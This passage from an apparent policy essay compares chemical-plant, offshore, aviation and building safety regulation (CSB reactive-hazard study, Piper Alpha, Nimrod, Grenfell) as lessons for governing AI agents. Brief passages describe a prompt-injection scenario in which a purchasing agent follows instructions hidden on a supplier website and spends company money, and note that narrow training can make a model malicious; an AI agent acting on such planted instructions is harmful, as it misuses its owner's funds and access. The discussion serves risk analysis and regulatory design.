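The Supreme Beef problem would also arise with AI agents, because a shop that installs one usually buys the underlying model from a developer, just as the grinder bought trimmings. If a regulator measured only the finished agent's failures, the shop could blame the model and the developer could blame the shop's safeguards. Paired tests, like those FSIS proposed for poultry, would help separate the two causes. The regulator could test the model as delivered, then test the agent with the shop's safeguards in place.

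## Chemical plants: what incident and release data show

Chemical plants are a closer comparison than meat plants for AI failures that arise from combinations. Meat plants mostly deal with a short list of familiar bacteria, while the danger in a chemical plant can depend on which substances the company keeps together, at what temperature and in what quantity. American chemical plants have also worked under management-based rules since 1992, long enough to build up a record of accidents.

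### A list of chemicals and a duty to plan

*Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) traces the American rules to two disasters. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, and an explosion at a plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 in 1989. Congress then ordered two agencies to act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996 to protect the public and the environment.

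Both rules apply to plants that keep more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, and both impose management duties on those plants. OSHA's list has 137 highly hazardous chemicals, plus a class of flammable ones. EPA's has 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. Covered plants must train their staff, maintain their equipment and review changes before making them. EPA also requires them to estimate the consequences of a worst-case release and to report their accidents from the previous five years.

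The main planning duty is the process hazard analysis. A team that includes someone with experience of the process works out what could go wrong, what would happen if the controls failed, and how people might make mistakes. The team must revisit the analysis at least every five years. It can choose among several methods, including a checklist.

Another method, the hazard and operability study, works without a list of accidents. The team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "as well as" with features such as flow and temperature. The table shows part of a study for an imaginary plant that makes a dye by slowly adding chemical A to chemical B in a water-cooled tank.

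| Guide word and feature | Possible cause | Possible result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling water | The pump fails | The reaction makes heat faster than the tank loses it, and runs away | Backup pump |
| More of chemical A | A valve sticks open | The reaction speeds up and the tank overheats | Automatic shut-off |
| Water as well as chemical B | A cooling pipe leaks into the tank | Water reacts with B and gives off gas | Pressure relief vent |

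The third row prompts the team to consider a leak that has never happened at the plant. But somebody must still know, or find out, that water reacts with chemical B. If the whole team believes the two are harmless together, it will record the leak as a minor fault.

### 167 reactive incidents

In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite, both of which react with water. Water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical failure. The workers noticed heat and a foul smell. The mixture ignited while they were emptying the blender, and five employees died.

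OSHA's rule did not cover either ingredient. The agency had chosen its reactive chemicals from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association publication, which gives instability ratings from 0 to 4, and had included only those rated 3 or 4. Aluminium powder was rated 1 and sodium hydrosulfite 2. The company that ordered the blend had rated the mixture 3 on its safety data sheet.

The case appears in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but can't make rules. CSB staff searched more than 40 sources for serious accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions. They found 167 that occurred in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 killed a total of 108 people. The table compares three places where someone might have looked for a warning.

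| Possible warning | Share of the 167 incidents |
|---|---|
| Published literature documented the hazard | Over 90% |
| OSHA's or EPA's rule covered the chemicals | Under half |
| The fire association rated the chemicals 3 or 4 | 10% |

The ratings performed badly because the fire association designed them for emergency crews, who need to know how a substance behaves in a fire. The ratings describe how each substance behaves at ordinary temperatures, either alone or with water. Yet 36% of the incidents involved contact between incompatible substances, and 35% were runaway reactions. In 1997, for example, an explosion at a warehouse in Arkansas killed three firefighters. It most likely happened because sacks of a pesticide were too close to a hot pipe. The pesticide had no rating, and OSHA's rule did not cover the warehouse.

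A longer list of single substances would not have solved this problem, and a list of combinations would soon become unmanageable. A set of n substances forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so OSHA's 137 chemicals alone form 9,316. The roughly 200,000 chemicals in national and international regulations form about 20 billion, without considering temperature, quantity or a third ingredient. A plant that keeps 30 chemicals has only 435 pairs to check, and free software can flag many of the dangerous ones. A company can examine its own combinations much more easily than a regulator can examine everyone's, which is a good practical argument for a management duty.

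Whether a hazard counts as unlisted depends on which list is used. More than half the incidents involved chemicals outside the regulators' lists, but fewer than a tenth involved hazards missing from the published literature. In the earlier formula for remaining risk, u (the share of harm from unlisted pathways) would be large for a company that relied on the regulators' lists and probably much smaller for one that searched the literature. Most of these accidents were therefore not emergent failures, since the reaction had already been described and the people running the plant either had not read the description or had not acted on it.

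That comparison probably overstates the library's usefulness. Investigators checked the literature after an accident, when they knew which chemicals had reacted, but a plant's staff would have had to find the right page among thousands without knowing this.

CSB also acknowledged that the study's incidents were only a sample, too incomplete to show how often such accidents happen or whether they were becoming more common. More than half of the study period came before OSHA's rule, so many of the accidents can show only what the list would have missed had it been in force. A high share of accidents outside the lists is also compatible with a management duty that works well where it applies, because if the rules prevented accidents at the plants they covered, most of the remaining accidents would happen elsewhere.

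Sources gave causes or lessons for only a fifth of the incidents, or about 33. More than 60% of the incidents with some causal information involved poor hazard identification or evaluation.

### Fifteen years of the same recommendation

CSB concluded that "using lists of chemicals is an inadequate approach" to covering reactive hazards. It asked OSHA to extend the rule to dangerous combinations and conditions, using objective criteria such as how much heat a reaction releases. It also found that neither rule required companies to consider reactive hazards in their analyses. It wanted OSHA to require this explicitly and suggested factors to consider, such as how fast a reaction produces gas and what a contaminant would do. That would have added a short checklist to the hazard analysis, so that teams would consider these hazards whichever method they chose.

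One advantage of a list over such criteria is that a manager can tell whether it covers a plant by checking the stockroom. If coverage depends on the heat of a reaction, the company must do part of a hazard analysis, testing or calculating that heat, before it knows whether the rule requires an analysis. The rule most needs to reach the companies that are least likely to do this. At its 2002 public hearing, CSB raised a possible solution when it asked whether every chemical manufacturer should have to do at least a basic check for reactive hazards. OSHA and EPA declined to take part in the hearing.

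A year after the study, CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that the board was investigating six more reactive incidents and that the process safety rules had covered none of the processes involved, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards*. OSHA did publicise the problem, but a slide in its *CSB Study & Report* (2004) states the 90% finding more strongly, as meaning that the information needed to prevent the accidents was publicly available. This is a stronger claim because a book that describes a reaction doesn't necessarily explain how to run a plant safely.

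In February 2017, CSB's *Process Safety Management Fact Sheet* still called on OSHA and EPA to cover reactive chemicals, and noted that their rules had changed little since the 1990s. EPA had published amendments to its rule in January 2017, and amended it again in 2024. In 2026 it was working on changes to several of the 2024 amendments, with the stated aims of avoiding duplicate requirements, realigning the rule with OSHA's and removing unnecessary burdens. None of these aims would extend the rule to reactive chemicals.

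### Accident records under the two rules

The reactive chemicals study mainly tests the lists. Judging the management duty would require knowing whether accidents declined at the plants that had to carry it out.

Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but this is little evidence of whether the rules worked. OSHA introduced its standard halfway through that decade, and plants did not have to send EPA their first plans until June 1999. OSHA's standard also does not require companies to report process accidents to the agency, so nobody was collecting the figures that would best have shown whether it worked.

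*Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) compared the available data with OSHA's projections. OSHA had projected that the standard would cut risk by 80% in its sixth to tenth years and prevent 264 deaths a year. But accident reports to EPA for 1995 to 1999 showed no statistically significant trend, and researchers in Europe, which had similar rules, had found a roughly constant number of major accidents.

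The rule may have fallen short of OSHA's projection partly because the projection was too high. If the 264 deaths it was projected to prevent each year were 80% of the total, OSHA must have expected about 330 deaths a year without it. The incidents CSB counted killed an average of five people a year. Among about 15,200 plants that reported to EPA, only about 17 had a fatal accident between 1996 and 2000. Neither figure is directly comparable with OSHA's estimate, since CSB counted only reactive incidents and the EPA reports cover years when OSHA's rule was already in force. Still, they suggest that OSHA's estimate of deaths without the rule was far too high, in which case no rule could have saved as many lives as OSHA projected.

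Rosenthal and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing decline. Good management systems may not prevent major accidents, or the rules may not have led companies to adopt good systems. They favour the second explanation, which may well be right but is hard to test without a way to recognise a good system before an accident happens. They acknowledge that neither EPA nor the European Union had provided one. European officials had traced over 85% of reported accidents partly to management failures, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody knew how many accident-free plants had the same failings. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore proposed comparing management at plants that had reported accidents with management at plants that had not.

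Results were somewhat better in a second set of reports to EPA. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 plants that filed reports in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005. Reported accidents fell significantly between the two periods, even though the plants held more hazardous chemicals relative to the legal thresholds. Nearly all the improvement was in accidents that injured employees or contractors. Accidents that affected people or property outside the plant did not decline, nor did the severity of accidents.

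Reported injuries may have fallen because companies moved workers into protected control rooms, which would reduce injuries without preventing releases. Companies may also have changed which injuries they reported, and Kleindorfer and colleagues consider this a reasonable explanation for at least some of the fall. They had no comparison group of similar plants outside the rule, so even a real decline in injuries could have had another cause.

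The list of chemicals may have reduced risk in a way that neither explanation covers. The number of plants filing reports fell from 15,145 to 12,065, largely because companies cut their stocks, diluted their chemicals to get below the thresholds, or switched to safer materials. Some water treatment works, for instance, replaced chlorine gas, so they can no longer release it, whatever goes wrong. But some of the plants that stopped reporting may have just failed to file.

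### Everyday injuries and major accidents

Major accidents are rare, so a more common event that predicted them would be very useful to regulators. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the rate of everyday workplace injuries and illnesses did so, by matching injury records with accident reports for 1,086 plants between 1996 and 2000.

Plants that had suffered a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage had fewer everyday injuries and illnesses than the others, averaging 2.62 per 100 workers a year compared with 3.46. This is because different industries have different dangers. Petrochemical plants had enormous hazards but few everyday injuries, while poultry processors had many everyday injuries but kept relatively few hazardous chemicals.

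Elliott and colleagues corrected for this with a score for each plant's hazard:

H = Σ log₂(largest quantity on site / legal threshold)

The score is a sum over the listed chemicals at the plant. One chemical at four times its threshold scores 2, as do two chemicals each at twice their threshold. After this correction, there was no statistically significant link between everyday injuries and major accidents. Plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year may have had a higher risk of major accidents, but this could have been due to chance. Only 53 of the matched plants had an accident in the serious category, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. Because the score simply adds up the chemicals, it also gives no extra weight to substances that are dangerous together, and neither do the rules.

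After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel concluded that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its processes were safe. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it took falling counts of wrong answers or small unauthorised payments as evidence that catastrophes were less likely. Those counts are still worth keeping for the harms they measure directly.

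### Toxic releases in 14 states

The best statistical evidence for management-based rules concerns pollution. In the early 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, for example, requires a plan but does not limit emissions, prescribe equipment, or make companies carry out the plan.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used these laws as a natural experiment. She tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared the change in toxic releases at plants subject to the laws with the change at other plants. This comparison removes any trend that affected all plants equally.

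Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants with a planning duty reduced their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. This is much better evidence than the accident records provide, and it shows that a duty to plan can change what companies do even without a required result.

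The comparison can't rule out every other cause. States that passed planning laws may also have inspected factories more strictly or had more active environmental groups. An early difference also may not last, because a company may find the cheapest savings, such as fixing a wasteful cleaning process, in its first plan and have fewer left for later ones.

The companies also reported the releases themselves, and only for chemicals they used above certain thresholds. Suppose a plant must report a chemical if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year, and it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500. Its actual releases might fall from 2,100 pounds to 1,900, but its reported releases would fall from 2,100 to zero. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, describe a companion study of Massachusetts which found that this effect could account for up to 40% of the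 decline in reported releases there. The effect would largely cancel out of Bennear's comparison if plants everywhere dropped below thresholds at the same rate, but her estimate would be too high if planning laws gave plants an extra reason to drop below them.

Toxic releases are nevertheless far easier to study than disasters. Factories release chemicals every year, usually in amounts they can estimate, so 31,000 factories produce a lot of data. The planning duty was also unusually likely to succeed, because a company that wastes less of a chemical can buy less of it. A company sees no such saving when it guards against an explosion that would probably never have happened.

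Other research in Coglianese and Nash's review found weaker results. One study examined a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers, launched in 1998. Its members reported large improvements since 1992, but many of these happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies deserve wider use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese later argued for using them on AI, but his argument rests more on the weakness of the alternatives than on a stronger record.

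### Chemical mixtures and combinations of AI systems

AI systems resemble reactive chemicals in that parts that each pass a check can be dangerous in combination. An agent that only reads suppliers' websites is fairly harmless, and so is one that only places orders from a fixed list. An agent that does both can follow instructions hidden on a website and spend the company's money. A rule that applied only to certain AI models, regardless of what their owners connected them to, would have the same gap as OSHA's list.

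A company can look for such combinations the way a chemical plant does. The imaginary stock agent might have access to supplier websites, email, the ordering system, payment details, sales records and a pricing agent. Those six connections make 15 pairs, which a small team could discuss in an afternoon. The team could also use guide words, such as applying "other than" to the supplier in each order to ask what the agent does when it encounters an unapproved supplier. They could then find the fault with a few test orders, even though no risk register mentioned it.

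The chemical team can answer its questions much more easily than the AI team can. It can look up most dangerous reactions in a reference book, or heat a small sample in a laboratory and measure what happens. The result will still hold next year for the same mixture under the same conditions. The AI team has few published results, and those may not apply to its model or task. In the experiments on teams of agents, the model whose team fell furthest short of a single agent on one task had the smallest shortfall on the other. A public database of dangerous AI combinations, like the one CSB wanted for chemical tests, would need new entries whenever developers released a model.

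Guide words also depend on a description of the process. A chemical engineer can draw every pipe into the tank, and an AI team can draw every connection to an agent, but nobody can yet map how training on one subject changes behaviour on another. A team that carefully reviewed the plan for training a model on unpopular musical tastes would have found no step at which to ask whether the model might become malicious.

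## Oil platforms, aircraft and buildings: what accident inquiries found

An official inquiry can often show how a particular disaster happened despite the rules in force, which figures on accidents and releases can't. This is because its chair can call witnesses, read a company's internal papers and spend years on a single event. Four well-known cases cover three kinds of rule. The Piper Alpha oil platform operated under prescriptive rules. The Nimrod, a military aircraft, had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe, which some management-based rules require. New Zealand's leaky houses and London's Grenfell Tower came under outcome-based rules, which stated what a wall must achieve and let builders choose the method.

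### The bias of starting from a disaster

An accident inquiry examines rules after they have failed, so its chair tends to find fault with whichever kind was in force. In 1990 a Scottish judge criticised detailed rules and recommended safety cases. In 2009 an English barrister described a safety case that had missed obvious dangers. New Zealand's reformers blamed a flexible building code and brought back detailed requirements. Someone who knew only one of these cases could easily conclude that the kind of rule it involved was the problem.

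Warning signs are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a 2018 speech, Cullen, the judge who investigated Piper Alpha, observed that signs of danger had frequently preceded major accidents. But investigators rarely look for the same signs in places that had no accident. Britain had 217 offshore installations in 1988. If half of them had had an alarming report from an engineer, there would have been a 50% chance of finding one at Piper Alpha, even if such reports were useless for predicting which platform would burn.

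Inquiries are much better evidence of how a failure happened, because they can establish who had which document, when they had it, and what they did with it.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, operated by Occidental. On 6 July 1988 one of its two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid, stopped working. The night shift tried to start the other pump, which was out of service for maintenance. Nobody had told them that a safety valve was missing from that pump's pipework and that the metal plate in its place did not seal.

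Condensate escaped and exploded. The blast cut the main power and disabled the control room, and the fire-water supply soon failed. Within an hour and a half, the fire had ruptured gas pipelines that ran through the platform. Many of the crew had stayed in the accommodation block, and nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. The disaster killed 167 people from the platform and the rescue boats. Sixty-one of the crew survived, most by climbing down ropes or hoses or jumping into the sea.

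The platform already had a permit-to-work system meant to prevent this. Staff needed written permission for each job so that it would not conflict with other work. Cullen found that staff routinely operated the system in a "casual and unsafe manner". A rigger had died nine months earlier after similar failures, and the changes that followed had no lasting effect.

Consultants also warned managers in 1986 that a prolonged gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. Early in 1988, the company's facilities engineering manager reported that a large fire could destroy the platform's structural integrity within 10 to 15 minutes. Cullen found that managers had rejected underwater shut-off valves and fireproofing as impractical, and had never assessed the hazards systematically.

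The Department of Energy had inspected the platform in June 1987 and June 1988. Vielvoye (1990) reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". For example, many sprinkler nozzles were blocked with scale, a long-standing problem that an inspector could have found. In the parliamentary debate on the inquiry's findings (Hansard, 1990), an opposition spokesman said that the department had employed just eight full-time field inspectors for the 217 installations. The energy secretary replied that the department had doubled its inspectors to 60 since 1980.

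Cullen also criticised the rules themselves. Many imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, had fallen behind the technology, and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of wider safety. According to The Independent, he thought this approach had held back offshore safety by "many years".

His evidence supports a change of regulator more strongly than a change of rule. The blocked nozzles and carelessly handled permits were failures to follow ordinary precautions, and a competent inspector with a checklist might have caught them. The gas pipelines are better evidence for a management-based rule. The danger depended on how one platform's pipes, walls and living quarters were arranged, and the company's engineers had described it. A duty to show that analysis to a regulator might have forced managers to respond to it.

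### What a safety case has to show

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The main one was that each operator should write a safety case. The idea was not new. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Some British chemical plants had also had to submit safety reports since 1984, but Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, explains that those reports only had to provide information. An offshore operator would have to demonstrate that:

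1. it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident;
2. it had evaluated the risks;
3. it had reduced them, or would reduce them, to the lowest level that was "reasonably practicable"; and
4. its management system was good enough to keep the installation within the law, and arrangements existed to audit it.

Under the third point, a company can decline a precaution only if its cost is so disproportionate to the risk that paying it would be unreasonable. The company, not the regulator, must prove this.

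The regulator must also accept the case, and after November 1995 no installation could legally operate without an accepted one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy in 1991, and Barrell headed its new offshore division. His staff grew in the first year from about 100 to 226, of whom 108 were inspectors. Any later improvement could therefore have come from better inspection as well as from the safety cases.

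Britain also kept prescriptive rules. Cullen wanted lifeboats with room for 150% of the crew and, for each person, a smokehood that would last at least ten minutes, both of which are useful whatever starts the fire.

### What the North Sea figures show

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined 13 safety cases that contained enough figures to compare risks before and after planned repairs. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, about 70%. These figures were estimates from the safety cases, not recorded deaths. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, and HSE acknowledged that the regulations were unlikely to be its only cause. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Most of the others credited Cullen's findings.

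HSE's records of its own reviews are more informative about the safety case itself. By March 1995 its staff had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample, about 40% of issues concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Some companies installed new equipment or improved fire protection as a result. So these reviewers could find faults in a company's analysis, unlike most American meat inspectors.

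Workers understood the process less well. More than one in five of the 1,102 who returned a questionnaire thought HSE itself wrote the safety cases. Many managers complained about paperwork, but the worry they raised most often was that detailed rules would return.

Leak records cover a longer period. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* gives 61 major or significant releases in 2008/09, then 85 and 73 in the next two years. *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), from the industry's trade body, OEUK, shows 27 significant releases in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and no major ones in either year. The number has clearly fallen, but these are counts, not rates, and the British North Sea now produces much less oil and gas. The counts also depend on how releases are classified. According to HSE minutes (2025), officials downgraded some significant gas releases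 in 2024 because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate.

No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but this is limited evidence that the regulations introduced in 1993 made platforms safer. Suppose the old rules would have allowed one such disaster every 20 years on average. Even with no improvement, there would have been about a 19% chance of no such disaster in the 32 years after the new regulations took effect (0.95³²). In 2017 more than 1,750 kg of oil and gas escaped inside a leg of Shell's Brent Charlie platform. In HSE's *Shell UK fined £560,000 following major hydrocarbon release*, an inspector says there are still several releases in most years that could be catastrophic if they ignited.

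### North Sea and American rules

In a 2018 study, the National Academies compared the British and Norwegian systems with the American one. The committee classed the North Sea rules as management-based, though people often call them "goal-setting" or "performance-based". Both countries also kept specific rules, such as a minimum number of escape routes. Their regulators publish guidance that points to detailed industry standards, and companies often make their case by promising to follow those standards.

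The American system contains hundreds of detailed rules, and the larger difference is in how officials enforce them.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore installations | More than 2,000 | About 320 |
| Regulator's staff | About 120 inspectors | About 125 people in the offshore division |
| Typical inspection | Short and sometimes unannounced | Announced, by a team of specialists, for two or three days |
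| Formal notices in a year | 2,400 (2016) | 35 (2015) |

British officials found more than 750 breaches in 2015 but settled most of them without a formal notice. They also help companies improve their safety cases and charge them for the time. Norway goes further and places teams of officials in the companies' onshore control rooms. This takes expert staff and a lot of trust. The public sees little of this work because it cannot inspect British safety cases.

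American regulators proposed a management-based rule in 2006 because detailed rules had not led companies to analyse job hazards or communicate well with contractors. They did not issue it until six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010. Many companies then adopted standard programmes instead of ones that fitted their own operations. The regulators at first let companies audit themselves, but later required outside audits instead.

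The committee did not rank the systems. Norway's regulator estimated that the risk of a major accident had halved in a decade, using an index that gives more weight to the kinds of incident most likely to become disasters. This is a sensible way to learn from near misses, but the result depends on the weights. The British and Norwegian officials, companies and unions who briefed the committee all believed that management-based rules had made major accidents less likely. However, they ran or worked under those rules themselves, and they accepted that the effect was hard to measure.

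### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe carrying air at about 400°C, in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to BAE Systems, the manufacturer. Producing it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that review, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He later became a judge and retold the story in a speech to nuclear engineers. In it, Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case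 Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, listed what had gone wrong:

- Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the case, and very few of them knew it existed.
- About 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.
- Officials accepted the case as complete during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The hazard was therefore on the list, but the authors had not dealt with it and nobody insisted that they should. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the work into "a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise" (his summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Crews had seen fuel leaks since the 1970s and had come to regard them as normal.

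He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants, some of whom had never visited the aircraft, wrote long documents that gave trivial and catastrophic hazards equal attention. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was any good. Cullen had heard the same complaint about railway safety cases in an inquiry some years earlier.

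Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its own short safety cases, with crews and engineers playing a major part. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because someone who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is. He did not recommend a return to detailed rules.

### Defenders and critics of safety cases

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, wrote a paper critical of safety cases that drew on the Nimrod accident. She warned of confirmation bias, which Haddon-Cave had hoped to counter by renaming safety cases. She also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others.

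Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop the British offshore system at HSE, points out in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gave no source for the claim about accident rates. He calls the Nimrod a seriously flawed model and argues that the answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator who challenges the safety case. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar problem, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

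The reply is persuasive about the Nimrod, where the ministry was both the customer and the body that accepted the safety case. But it also implies that the benefit of safety cases depends heavily on the regulator. A government that required them without hiring people able to find their flaws would be copying the arrangement that failed.

Wilkinson and Leveson agree that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Habli and his co-authors, whose university, York, did much of the research behind modern safety cases, also agree. They call the evidence "poor" and say it consists largely of interviews and accounts of single projects. They want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed standards for one industry, and to explain how each is supposed to change engineers' behaviour. A direct trial would be very expensive because a company would have to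 do the same safety work twice.

Woolfson, a critic of the offshore industry, argued that companies used the language of "modern goal-setting" to resist any rule with a specific target, calling such rules old-fashioned. Cullen had recommended both goal-setting rules and rules with specific targets.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced differing local rules with a national performance-based code. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building but did not say how. A builder could follow an official "acceptable solution" or persuade the local council that an alternative would work. Owners could also hire a private certifier to do the council's checks.

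The requirement specified an outcome and addressed one way a building could fail, but nobody could measure that outcome in time. A wall that leaks slowly looks the same as a dry one when an inspector approves it, and the frame may have been rotting for years by the time the owner notices mould.

During the 1990s, builders put up thousands of houses with flat, plaster-like cladding, complicated roofs and little or no overhang to keep rain off the walls. In many of them, water got in around windows and joints and could not drain or dry out. Councils and certifiers often accepted cladding based on the manufacturer's literature, without tests of the whole wall as builders would assemble it. Inspectors visited each site only a few times and might never see the critical joints.

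A change in the timber made the damage much worse. Builders had long used pine treated with boron, mainly to protect it from wood-boring insects. In the mid-1990s, a revised standard allowed untreated, kiln-dried pine in wall frames because drying reduced the risk from insects. But the boron had also slowed rot. A control used mainly against one hazard had been limiting the harm from another, and people discovered this only after removing it.

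A government-appointed group under Don Hunn, a former senior civil servant, investigated in 2002 and found failures throughout the system, from design to inspection. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the American political scientist Peter May blamed a lack of accountability. Officials can hold a builder to account for following the instructions in a prescriptive code, but a performance-based code requires somebody to be accountable for the result. New Zealand gave builders the flexibility of a performance-based code without making anyone effectively responsible for checking that the walls would stay dry.

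In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. A decade later the writer Peter Dyer estimated the cost at NZ$47 billion. Many builders and developers had closed their companies by the time owners sued, so councils had to pay much of the compensation. The threat of liability therefore did little to deter the people who had made the mistakes.

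Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004. It abolished the old building authority, introduced licences for builders and designers, and made councils meet national standards for checking plans. The official solution for walls became far more detailed. Designers now score each wall for features such as wind exposure, height and roof overhang, and a high enough score requires a drained gap behind most types of cladding. The timber rules again required treatment for most wall frames.

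New Zealand has kept its building code performance-based and mainly tightened the checks and guidance around it. Canada's experience suggests this was reasonable. Vancouver had a similar wave of rotting apartment blocks in the 1980s and 1990s under a more prescriptive code, so a flexible code can't fully explain New Zealand's failures.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread to the outside of the building and reached the top in less than half an hour. Seventy-two people died. A refurbishment completed the year before had added combustible insulation to the outside walls and covered it with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

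English law required the external walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Parliament had replaced detailed building rules with broad requirements of this kind in the 1980s. Official guidance, Approved Document B, described ways to meet them. Following the guidance did not guarantee compliance with the law, but much of the industry treated it as if it did.

The guidance allowed panels on a tall building if their surface met a standard called Class 0. That standard relied on small-scale tests of how a surface behaves in a fire, which could reveal little about how a plastic core would behave once the aluminium around it had failed. So a designer could cite the right classification for a wall that did not resist fire.

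The public inquiry, under the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation:

- Arconic, which made the panels, had tests from 2005 showing that they burned much worse when folded into boxes, the form used at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It withheld these results from the body that certified the product.
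- Celotex, which made most of the insulation, strengthened a fire test with fire-resistant boards and did not mention them in its marketing.
- Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, relied for years on a 2005 test of an earlier version of its product.

The government had warnings too. In 2001 it commissioned a large-scale test of similar panels, which burned violently, but it did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. In 2013 a coroner investigating an earlier London fire, which had killed six people, asked for clearer guidance, but officials had not finished revising it when Grenfell burned.

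On the project itself, the architect, the contractors and the fire engineer each assumed that someone else was responsible for the wall's safety. The council's building control officers approved the work without scrutinising it properly. Residents had complained about fire safety for years, but had no power over the choice of cladding.

In response, England banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential blocks over 18 metres tall in December 2018. This rule is prescriptive and requires no judgment about whether a wall is "adequate". An independent review by Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, had recommended a system closer to the offshore one, and the Building Safety Act 2022 created it. Owners or managers of residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys must assess the risks of fire and structural collapse and summarise their safety case in a report.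 Developers need a new regulator's approval before they start work on such a building and again before anyone moves in.

The inquiry made 58 recommendations, and in February 2025 the government accepted all of them, though nine only in principle. The recommendations included a single regulator for the construction industry and a clear warning in the guidance that following it may not satisfy the law. In January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator from HSE to a separate body, as a step towards the single regulator. Much of the rest, including a full revision of the fire guidance, had yet to be done.

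The main practical difficulty has been the regulator's capacity. By 2025 approvals for new towers were often taking far longer than the 12 weeks set in law, and builders blamed the delays for holding up new homes. The regulator also has about 12,500 occupied tall blocks to assess over five years, or about 2,500 a year, while HSE's offshore specialists review about 100 safety cases a year. The building cases are simpler, but at 25 times the offshore rate the regulator will struggle to do more than check that each document is complete.

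### Knowledge, checking and reasons to act

The four cases look less contradictory when the comparison is between people instead of kinds of rule.

| | Who knew of the hazard | Who could check | Who had reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Managers had engineers' and consultants' warnings | Government inspectors, who looked only superficially | The crew, who depended on managers to pay for changes |
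| Nimrod | Crews and engineers knew of the fuel leaks | The ministry, which accepted the case without testing it | The crews, whom nobody consulted |
| Leaky buildings | Some building researchers and tradespeople | Councils and private certifiers, who relied largely on documents | Owners, who could not see inside the walls |
| Grenfell Tower | Manufacturers and government officials | Certifiers and the council, who did not probe the evidence | Residents, who had no say over the cladding |

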